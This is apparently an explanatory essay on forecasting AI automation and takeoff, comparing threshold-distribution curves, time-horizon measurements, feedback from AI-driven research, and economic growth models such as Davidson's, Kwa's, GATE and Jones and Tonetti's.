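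On this curve AI never automates everything, a deliberately conservative choice. The AI Futures model, which Kwa's note simplifies, uses a logistic curve for coding that levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at a definite level of effective compute. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, but it has a large effect on when automation nears completion. If Kwa's curve had the same ceiling, with 1/v at 2.8 and the same 35% start, it would reach 99% after 3.8 years instead of 5.7, and 100% after 4.0 years instead of never. After one year, the automated share would be 58% with the higher ceiling and 57% without it, a difference too small for any survey or experiment to detect.

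### Long tails, bounded tails and wages

Korinek and Suh want to know whether there will always be work that only people can do, so they compare distributions with and without an upper limit. Without one, they use a Pareto distribution:

share left to people = E^−λ

E is now in units of the simplest task's threshold. A smaller λ means a thicker tail, with more tasks at very high thresholds. Each OOM of effective compute automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If effective compute grows at rate g, the share of tasks left to people shrinks at rate λ × g. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, that rate is 1% a year.

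With an upper limit, their formula is:

automated share = 1 − (1 − log E ÷ log E_max)^β

E_max is the threshold of the hardest task. They set β to 1, which reduces the formula to log E ÷ log E_max, a straight line in log E of the kind *GATE* uses. They choose E_max so that full automation arrives after 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The date of full automation is therefore an assumption in their model, and the results describe what happens to the economy before then.

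The main argument for a limit is that the human brain has finite computing power, so no task that people can do requires an infinite amount. One argument against a limit is that people may decide that priests, judges and lawmakers should stay human, which would have the same economic effect as if those tasks were too complex for any machine.

The shape of the tail determines what happens to wages. In the model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the scarcest ones limit output. When machines take over some tasks, workers move to the rest. If capital accumulates fast enough, machine work becomes abundant, human work becomes scarce by comparison, and wages rise. If automation moves faster than investment, workers crowd into too few tasks and their wages fall to the return on a machine doing the same work.

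With a Pareto tail and Korinek and Suh's illustrative parameters, the effect of automation on wages changes when the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9% a year, and again at 18%. Below 9%, wages grow at twice the rate of automation, so faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse to the return on capital and stay there.

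A long tail therefore protects wages only if it is thick enough for how fast compute grows. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a limit of 18% a year allows each OOM to automate at most about 15% of the remaining tasks. Near the top of Kwa's curve, each OOM automates at least 42%, even at the slowest setting. AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, but the difference would have to be very large for wages to keep rising while compute grows that fast.

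When the distribution has an upper limit, wages collapse however much people save. In the 20-year scenario they rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year scenario they collapse after about three years. A fourth scenario mixes the two distributions, so that AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of others. Wages also collapse early in this scenario, but around year nine enough capital has accumulated for them to start rising again. An early collapse in wages therefore doesn't show on its own whether they will recover.

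Even the optimistic result for thick tails can fail if a resource such as land or minerals is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource, earning a tenth of all income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years. By year 25 labour is no longer scarcer than capital, although many tasks still require people.

### Why the tail sets the date

The curves can give similar near-term forecasts and still differ by a decade on the timing of the last stage of automation. In the table below, all three start at 35% and initially rise by 21 percentage points a year, the slope of Kwa's curve when 1/v is 2.8. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year, with no feedback.

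| Curve | Share after one year | Years to 90% | Years to 99% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 56% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Logistic | 57% | 3.1 | 5.7 | Never |
| Pareto | 53% | 5.8 | 13.0 | Never |

After a year, the highest and lowest shares differ by less than five percentage points. Kwa's range for the starting share is 25 points wide, so we can't tell from today's data which curve is right. Yet the curves reach 99% ten years apart.

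More data of the same kind would help only slowly. Forecasters can locate a task's threshold only when they see AI go from failing at the task to succeeding. Until then, each failure shows only that the threshold is above today's effective compute. Forecasters will locate the thresholds of the hardest 10% of tasks last, and those thresholds determine when automation is complete.

A forecast's date depends almost as much on the target level of automation as on the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 2.5 years, as does each further tenfold cut in the share left to people. A forecast of "full automation" can therefore move by years depending on whether its author means 99%, 99.9% or everything. Forecasts of 50% or 80% automation are less affected by this ambiguity.

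### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Researchers can learn something about tasks that AI cannot do by timing people who do them. METR's time horizon uses this idea. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve of AI success against the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), predicted that within a decade AI agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten. Progress has since sped up. On METR's revised set of tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward.

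*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by METR in November 2026, puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed harder tasks because those behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*.

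Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI converts time horizons into an automated share in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli ranks AI research tasks by length and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. Above some length h₀, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail:

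share of hours left to people = share at h₀ × (h ÷ h₀)^−k

Here h is the time horizon and k is the tail index. Tadepalli estimates that k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^−1.31, or about 60%, of the remaining work. The range for k is 0.52 to 1.87, which gives a range of 30% to 73% for the share automated.

The estimate rests on only 15 long tasks. Tadepalli starts with the 96 METR tasks that have measured human times and fits the tail to those that take longer than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. The result also depends on where the tail begins, with k at 0.52 if it starts at one hour, 0.73 at two and 1.31 at four. A true Pareto tail would give roughly the same k each time. Missing data may explain part of the rise. METR's set includes 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured times, and a sample that lacks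 long tasks makes the tail look thinner than it is.

Tadepalli also checks the estimate against GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and gets 1.34. The match gives the estimate limited support because GDPval's published figures allow a fit only by number of tasks, and Tadepalli warns that the two estimates are not directly comparable. In a Pareto tail, weighting tasks by their hours lowers the index by exactly one, because long tasks contain more of the hours. An index of 1.34 by number is therefore 0.34 by hours, and each doubling of the horizon would automate only 21% of the remaining work.

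In the METR sample, tasks longer than four hours contain 74% of the working hours. By a rough calculation, AI with a 27-hour horizon would leave people 6% of the working hours if k is 1.31 and 27% if k is 0.52. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the share left to people would fall to 1% after another seven months with the higher k and after another 33 months with the lower.

Tadepalli makes no such forecast and uses the tail only to estimate how fast the share is changing. The 27-hour figure also comes from a newer set of tasks. But 94% is far above the figure of about 54% that Kwa's curve gives for November 2026 with 1/v at 2.8. At least one of the two estimates rests on a badly wrong assumption about how research work divides into tasks, or about what a time horizon means.

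A task's length may be a poor measure of its difficulty. Copying figures from a thousand invoices takes a person days, but each step is easy. A one-page proof may depend on an idea that almost nobody would have. Tadepalli justifies using length with an argument that draws on work by Toby Ord. An AI may have a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, so longer tasks are harder simply because they offer more chances to fail. This argument fits the invoices better than the proof, which is hard because it needs a rare idea.

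METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", and the average task has about three, with none having more than eight. Someone who spends 27 hours on a real research problem may spend much of that time working out what the problem is, which the benchmark leaves out.

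The same concern applies to the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, so work that is harder to check may not have sped up. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to treating a chart about software engineering as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Software tasks are at least relevant to Kwa's and Tadepalli's forecasts, which concern AI research, but they are a much weaker guide for *GATE*, which covers the whole economy.

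### Measuring the share directly

A company could avoid these conversions by listing its tasks and recording which ones AI does. The most detailed attempt so far is *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), by Favaro and Wright of the Anthropic Institute. As Tadepalli describes it, they divided Anthropic's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated it. They published only the overall shares, not the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot see which tasks remain or estimate a tail from them.

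Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also uses internal data, and reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. This share may differ from the automated share in a forecast, because staff may delegate work that they then have to check and correct, and may keep work that AI could do. If tasks are weighted by staff time, a task's weight falls as AI takes it over and people spend less time on it, so the remaining human work counts for more. To track the automated share over time, a company has to keep the original weights.

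Another method is to infer the share of tasks that are automated, f, from productivity. In Kwa's model, automated tasks take almost no time and people divide their effort among the rest, so research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f). A speed-up of 1.33 means that 25% of tasks are automated, and a doubling means 50%. Kwa suggests estimating the speed-up from randomised trials, from records of how people use coding agents, or by asking laboratory staff.

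The answers can be hard to interpret. A fourfold gain in productivity, the figure reported for Anthropic's staff with its Mythos model, would mean a share of 75%. Starting from 75% instead of 35% would shorten the time to reach 99% from 5.7 years to 3.8. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the figure means what it appears to. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift as it had observed. Redwood guesses that the pace would double if staff really worked five times as fast, even if nothing else changed. If Redwood is right, a "fourfold" gain must mean something weaker than staff doing all their work in a quarter of the time, and 75% is too high.

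Even a good measurement gives only the present share, so finding the slope of the curve takes at least two measurements made with the same method. Suppose a company finds a share of 35% and, a year later, 57%, while effective compute has grown 13-fold. Then 1/v is about 2.8, and 99% automation arrives 5.8 years after the first measurement. If the true second figure is 52%, 1/v is 3.7 and the wait is 7.5 years. If it is 62%, 1/v is 2.3 and the wait is 4.7 years. An error of five percentage points either way therefore leaves a range of almost three years, even if the logistic curve is exactly right.

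## Turning the automated share into a takeoff forecast

The automated share shows how much work AI can do at a given point, but a takeoff forecast also has to account for AI speeding up its own development. Once AI can do part of the work of AI research, effective compute grows faster and reaches the remaining thresholds sooner. To estimate how much sooner, modellers need a rule for how research effort improves software and another for how much people and AI produce together when each does only some of the tasks.

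### One turn of the loop

A larger automated share raises research output, which improves software efficiency and so raises effective compute. With more effective compute, AI passes more task thresholds, which raises the automated share again.

The link from research to software usually comes from growth economics. In *GATE* it has this form:

growth rate of software = c × research^p ÷ software^d

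"Software" is the efficiency multiplier, "research" is research effort, and c sets the overall pace. (The original notation uses λ for p and φ for d.) If p is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. If d is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, meaning that research drives growth, but growth fades unless research effort keeps rising.

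When effort grows steadily, each doubling of it eventually yields p/d doublings of software efficiency. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates this ratio at about 1.25 for software and 5 for computer hardware, with effort measured by cumulative spending. The basic condition for a software intelligence explosion is that p is larger than d. In that case, if AI did all the research and its effort rose in proportion to software efficiency, progress would speed up without any new chips.

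In the ten-task economy, effective compute grew by half an OOM a year no matter what AI could do. Suppose instead that half of that growth comes from chips and money, and the other half from software research when people do all of the research. If AI can do a fraction *a* of the tasks, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, as in Kwa's model.

| Automated share | Research speed-up | Years to next task, no feedback | Years with feedback | Years with feedback, if ideas get harder to find |
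|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Total | | 8.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 |

The last column uses Davidson's ratio of 1.25 and assumes that growing human effort would have kept software progress steady without AI, so any progress ahead of that schedule makes further progress harder. That added difficulty cancels about half the time that feedback saves.

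Most of the time is saved in the later steps. If ideas don't get harder to find, the first four steps take 3.1 years instead of four, and the last four take 1.5. A small speed-up at 30% automation therefore doesn't mean the feedback will stay weak.

### The ceiling that human tasks put on output

The table assumes that AI helps only by freeing people from automated tasks. AI may also do far more of those tasks than people ever did. How much that helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Modellers usually combine tasks with a constant-elasticity formula, which for equally important tasks is:

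output = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1) ÷ s

Here x is how much of each task gets done. When s is below one, ρ is negative, so a very large x adds almost nothing to the average and the scarcest tasks limit output. For example, if s is 0.5, ρ is −1, and doing each of two tasks once gives an output of 1. If AI then does one of them a million times while people still do the other once, output rises only to about 2.

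To find the most that AI can add, suppose it does a share a of the tasks in unlimited quantity. Those tasks drop out of the average. People, whose total labour is L, spread themselves over the rest, so each remaining task gets L ÷ (1 − a). The average is then (1 − a) × (L ÷ (1 − a))^ρ, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives the ceiling:

maximum output = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

Without AI, output is L, so the ceiling is easiest to read as a multiple of L:

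| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |
| 0.67 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Kwa's model uses the first row. *GATE* has a default of about 0.61, although its ceiling applies only to labour, and production also needs capital and land. Davidson's best guess is 0.67. The same arithmetic applies to research, with research done per year in place of output, so automating half of all research tasks would make research two to eight times faster on Davidson's figures.

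At 90% automation, the highest ceiling is 100 times the lowest, even though all four rows use the same tasks. At 100%, no row has a human ceiling.

The formula also holds only if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well. If everyone stays in their old line of work, the exponent becomes −s/(1 − s), and every ceiling is multiplied by 1 − a. At 90% automation and s = 0.61, the ceiling is 37 times L instead of 370. If s is also near zero, the ceiling stays close to L, so AI adds almost nothing until it can do every task.

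### Davidson's path from eight years to three

Davidson's simple calculation gives a takeoff of eight years. His full model treats human investment more carefully, including bottlenecks that the simple version ignores, which raises the estimate to about 12 years. Adding the effect of AI automating research and other work then lowers the estimate to about five years.

A short calculation explains the factor's approximate size. Suppose tasks lie evenly along the gap and progress speeds up by a factor of (1 − a)^−n. Going from no automation to full automation then takes 1/(n + 1) of the original time. If AI only frees people for other tasks, n is 1 and the time halves. If unlimited AI pushes research to Davidson's ceiling, n is 3 and the time falls to a quarter. The simulated factor of 2.5 lies between the factors of 2 and 4 in these two cases.

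The five-year figure uses one best guess for every input. To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs at random many times and records the length of takeoff in each run:

| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
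| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |

These figures cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100. The report's long summary puts the 90th percentile for all cognitive tasks at 11 years. The median is below five years for two reasons. The median gap in the simulations is narrower than Davidson's best guess of four OOMs, which shortens takeoff to about four years. AI research may also be much easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff by roughly another year because much of the research is already automated when takeoff begins.

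Takeoffs of less than a year mostly happen when the gap is small and developers can still put a larger fraction of the world's AI chips into one training run. They can then cross the gap largely by spending more, without waiting for better chips.

Davidson uses his own judgment to adjust the forecast for delays in training and deploying AI and for sudden jumps in ability, which the model omits. The median stays at three years, but the range widens to 0.3 years at the 10th percentile and 20 years at the 90th.

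Limits from physical capital are similarly uncertain. In the model, some tasks require equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would, without extra capital, raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

### Why a wider gap brings full automation forward

If a forecaster keeps the threshold for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP but widens the effective FLOP gap, takeoff gets longer. In Davidson's model, full automation also arrives earlier, because widening the gap lowers the thresholds below the top one, so AI starts to help with research sooner.

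The ten-task economy shows the effect. Effective compute starts at 10³⁰ FLOP, and the feedback is the simpler kind, in which ideas do not get harder to find:

| Effective FLOP gap | AI can do 20% of tasks | Length of takeoff | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 12 | 0 years | Year 12 |
| 4 OOMs | Year 4 | 4.7 years | Year 8.7 |
| 6 OOMs | Year 0 | 7.0 years | Year 7.0 |

With no gap, people have to cover all six OOMs without AI's help, whereas with a six-OOM gap AI helps from the start. Investment strengthens this effect in Davidson's model. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending on research and training grows faster. Widening the gap from four to seven OOMs lowers the compute needed to reach 6% from about 10³⁰·⁷ to 10²⁶·⁷ FLOP, so the investment boom starts much earlier.

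As a shortcut, the model's code divides the gap into seven equal steps and uses the same step size to place the thresholds below 20%, so raising the top of the distribution also lowers the bottom. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks require 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, while the 20% threshold stays at 10³². The 5% threshold then falls from 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier. But evidence that the hardest tasks are harder is no reason to think the easiest ones are easier. If the code instead holds the lower thresholds fixed, the wake-up date doesn't move, and takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

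With the top threshold fixed, feedback makes full automation arrive earlier when the gap is wider, but this predicts real events only if nothing else changes with the gap. Suppose the gap is wide because organisations struggle to fit AI into their work. The same difficulty could make AI a poor substitute for the people who remain, which would weaken the feedback. In Davidson's model, full automation comes later if the gap widens to seven OOMs while the elasticity of substitution in research falls from 0.67 to 0.44 and developers can no longer make up for a smaller training run with more computation at run time. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff therefore needs to know why it would be slow before drawing conclusions about the date of full automation.

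### Kwa's model, where compute does most of the work

Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its feedback fits on one line:

growth rate of software = (L ÷ (1 − a))^α × C^ζ ÷ software^β

L is now the number of human researchers, C is physical compute, and β plays the same role as d above. A deliberately cautious assumption is that no amount of AI output on automated tasks makes up for a shortage of human work on the remaining tasks.

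Labour's small exponent limits how much automation speeds up software progress. Kwa assumes that the exponents on labour (α) and compute (ζ) add up to between 0.8 and 1, with labour accounting for 12% to 35% of the total. At the midpoints of those ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. Automating 99% of research tasks then concentrates human labour a hundredfold on the remaining tasks but speeds up software progress only by 100^0.21, or 2.6 times, compared with 24 times for a hundredfold increase in compute.

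The weak feedback helps explain why the full model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, close to the autumn 2031 date found earlier without feedback. Even so, most runs have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Much of that increase comes from the assumed growth in compute, and some from a human workforce that doubles every year until 2029.

The forecast date depends most on β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and 1/v, which sets how slowly better AI turns into more automation. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is still 2034. If only 1/v changes, it must exceed 3.6 to move the median to 2036. Labour's share of research has little effect because compute and effective labour both grow fast, so progress is quick whichever matters more.

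Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. This conclusion is stronger than the inputs justify, because David Rein, an informed colleague, gives a range for 1/v that extends to 4.2, well above 3.6. Kwa also thinks it isn't feasible to test the model against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

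### GATE, where the loop runs through the whole economy

*GATE* measures research effort in money instead of researchers. Automation raises world output, and the planner spends part of the extra output on chips, research and training, which makes effective compute grow faster. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, on the model's default settings, growth in world output can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year when the share reaches about 50% to 70%.

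The human-task ceiling limits how long such growth could last. With 30% of tasks automated and s at 0.61, unlimited AI raises the labour part of the economy to at most 2.5 times its level without AI. Growth of 20% a year would reach that ceiling in about five years, and continuing at that pace would require AI to automate more tasks.

Potlogea and Ho added three assumptions to slow growth in the model: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never change tasks. Even with all three, world output grows by 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks, about the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Explosive growth still arrives around full automation. Bottlenecks from human tasks can delay it but not prevent it, because no human tasks remain at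 100% automation.

Potlogea and Ho present these results as qualitative insights and describe the default path as too aggressive to be plausible. On that path, growth is 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Optimal AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Adding investor uncertainty and the limit on captured value reduces initial investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output. They can't identify the main cause of the mismatch with actual investment, but suggest that investors may see flaws in the model or that the world may be investing too little.

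Forecasts for the last stage of automation deserve the least confidence. Between 90% and 99% automation, the ceiling at *GATE*'s default elasticity rises from 370 to 130,000 times L, so human labour soon stops being the main limit. Growth then depends on how fast firms can build chip factories, how much land and other natural resources the economy needs, and how much heat computers can safely release. *GATE* includes a formula for each limit, but no past economy shows which values to use. *GATE* also leaves out market power and the robotics needed for manual tasks, which makes growth look faster, and productivity gains unrelated to AI, which makes it look slower.

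### Weak links and much slower growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also lets automation speed up research, but annual growth in its main scenario reaches only 2.5% by 2075. It calls tasks "weak links" because output depends on the scarcest ones, and it sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.3. One reason for this value is that estimates of how easily machines replace labour average about 0.3, which should be an upper limit for individual tasks. Another is that the share of income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power, as expected if tasks are weak links, because people then spend less on something as it becomes abundant.

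In a first calculation, AI does all cognitive work, worth a third of output, with infinite productivity, and output rises by only 18%. This figure excludes any work that displaced workers could do in the remaining tasks. If they all moved to those tasks and did them equally well, the same formula would give an increase of about 48%, which is still far from explosive growth.

The full model starts from Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means that automation removed about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. To split productivity growth between machines and people, they assume that the tasks automated next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other human tasks. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard tends to be easy for machines. The assumption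 implies that machine productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity.

The automated shares come from asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge which ones machines did in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what its answers imply, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, so the historical estimate is much less certain than its precision suggests.

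Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the past pattern of private business, average income in 2060 is 13% above its previous trend. If every industry instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. In May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gave higher growth rates for the second scenario, rising from 4.7% to 7.3% and then 13%.

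In the slower scenario, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether AI eventually automates all tasks or leaves 3% to people. This difference decides the long-run outcome but, like the tails of threshold distributions, is barely detectable in early data.

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti give a simple approximation for the strength of this feedback, in which x is the percentage of remaining human tasks automated each year:

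feedback strength ≈ (0.5 + x ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ 3

Growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1. With s at 0.3, the result is about 1 for private business, where x is 1.7, and about 2 for computers, where x is 4. Raising s to *GATE*'s 0.61 while leaving x at 1.7 gives about 1.6. Both s and x matter, but forecasters disagree far more about x. The share of tasks left to people halves in about 41 years at 1.7% a year, and in about 17 years at 4%. Near the top of Kwa's curve, with 1/v at 2.8, the share halves in about nine months. Kwa's curve covers only AI research and is based on what AI can do, not what firms have put into use, but those differences would have to be enormous to account for the gap between nine months and 17 years or more.

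The most direct reply to Jones and Tonetti is that AI automates tasks faster than earlier machines did. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI broke the old trend about a decade ago, when systems began to learn skills that carry over between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The post predicts that robots will be able to do general human work by about 2030. No essential task would then require people, so slow-improving human labour would no longer limit growth, which the post predicts will reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

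The point about dates is sound, and the rapid growth of METR's time horizons supports it for software. The evidence for physical work is much thinner. Bayesian Investor asserts that the pattern extends to physical tasks and cites two research projects on robot dexterity, but these don't show that robots can soon rewire a house or care for a patient with dementia. Jones's slides caution with the example of self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than 20 years since they first succeeded in a 2005 competition. Jones argues that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, so a few physical tasks that are hard to automate could delay it for a long time.

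According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues' model of linked sectors allows unlimited growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Bottlenecks and the order of automation

Jones and Tonetti's simulation, like the AI forecasters' models, automates tasks in a fixed order. In place of effective compute it has a stock of ideas, which makes machines more productive at every task, and firms automate each task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. All four models therefore share the one-dimensional assumption, yet their forecasts range from 2.5% growth in 2075 to more than 20% when AI can do less than a third of all tasks. The models differ instead on the elasticity of substitution, the speed of automation and how freely resources can move.

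The human-task ceiling doesn't depend on the one-dimensional assumption. If tasks are equally important, an AI that can do tasks A to E leaves the same ceiling as one that can do F to J, because the formula uses only the automated share. Someone can therefore expect either severe bottlenecks or explosive growth, whether or not they think tasks are automated in a fixed order.

The order in which tasks are automated affects the feedback, because AI research uses some tasks more than others. Suppose research requires only A, C, E, G and I from the ten-task economy, and AI can do half of all tasks. Under the fixed order, it can do A to E, which include three of the five research tasks, so by the simple formula research goes 2.5 times as fast. If developers could choose which tasks to automate, they might pick the five research tasks, and no human work would hold research back. If AI could do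 only the other five, research would not speed up at all.

Some criticism of weak-link models is about this choice. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that the models assume a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, when in practice companies have strong incentives to aim innovation at the tasks that hold output back. If companies can do this, the hardest bottleneck tasks may be automated earlier than a fixed order allows, even if the elasticity of substitution is as low as Jones and Tonetti believe. Data on wages and income shares can help show how severe bottlenecks are, but they provide little evidence about the order of automation. To test that order, researchers have to compare which tasks successive AI systems can and can't do.

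## Testing whether one number predicts which tasks AI can do

Anyone with enough test results can check the assumption that effective compute alone predicts which tasks a model can do. If it holds, a model with more effective compute should pass every task that a model with less passes, and models with equal effective compute should pass the same tasks.

### The nested-order test

Suppose four models attempt four tasks, with these invented results:

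| Model | Effective compute | Summarise a report | Fix a software bug | Prepare a tax return | Run a marketing campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10²⁴ | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| M2 | 10²⁵ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| M3 | 10²⁶ | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Fail |
| M4 | 10²⁷ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In three of the columns, any fails come before the passes, as the assumption requires. The software bug is the exception, because M2 fixes it and M3 doesn't. The bug's threshold would therefore have to be both at or below 10²⁵ and above 10²⁶.

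No ranking of two models can explain their results if each passes a task that the other fails. Effective compute is hard to measure, so M3 may actually have less of it than M2, but that ranking wouldn't explain why M3 can prepare the tax return and M2 can't. Researchers can therefore run this test without knowing any model's effective compute.

Real models also succeed on some attempts and fail on others. If M2 fixes the bug 70% of the time and M3 90% of the time, a single attempt by each will make M2 look better in 7% of cases (0.7 × 0.1). To rule out such flukes, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, put each question to six models 20 times. They ranked the models by overall score on the benchmark and flagged every question on which lower-ranked models beat higher-ranked ones by more than chance would explain. If the order always held, they would flag about 5%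 of questions or fewer. They repeated the test with three sets of models:

| Benchmark | Content | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Models from several families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| PopQA | Facts, free answers | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| TriviaQA | Facts, free answers | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge, multiple choice | 32% | 27% | 31% |
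| GPQA | Graduate science, multiple choice | 56% | 48% | 58% |

The order nearly holds for competition mathematics but fails on about half of the graduate science questions. Hu and colleagues inspected examples of the flagged questions and found that some had wrong reference answers or duplicate options. The multiple-choice format may also break the order, because a weak model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a slightly better one may choose the same plausible wrong answer at every attempt.

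Guessing can't explain the flagged share on free-answer factual questions, which is still between 20% and 37%. This is probably because different models remember different facts. Ranking models by their scores on the same questions also favours the assumption that one number predicts which tasks AI can do, so ranking them by effective compute would probably produce more violations.

### The case for one scale

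A forecaster may not care about single questions if the exceptions cancel out over a whole benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how well a single number per model accounts for benchmark scores. Their formula is:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Each model gets one capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks.

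The formula fits the scores well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability number also predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come closer to testing effective compute itself. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay the same while training compute varies over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope between log compute and log time horizon explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after they corrected for how the developers had split compute between model size and data. But the sample has only 30 points,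 and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores.

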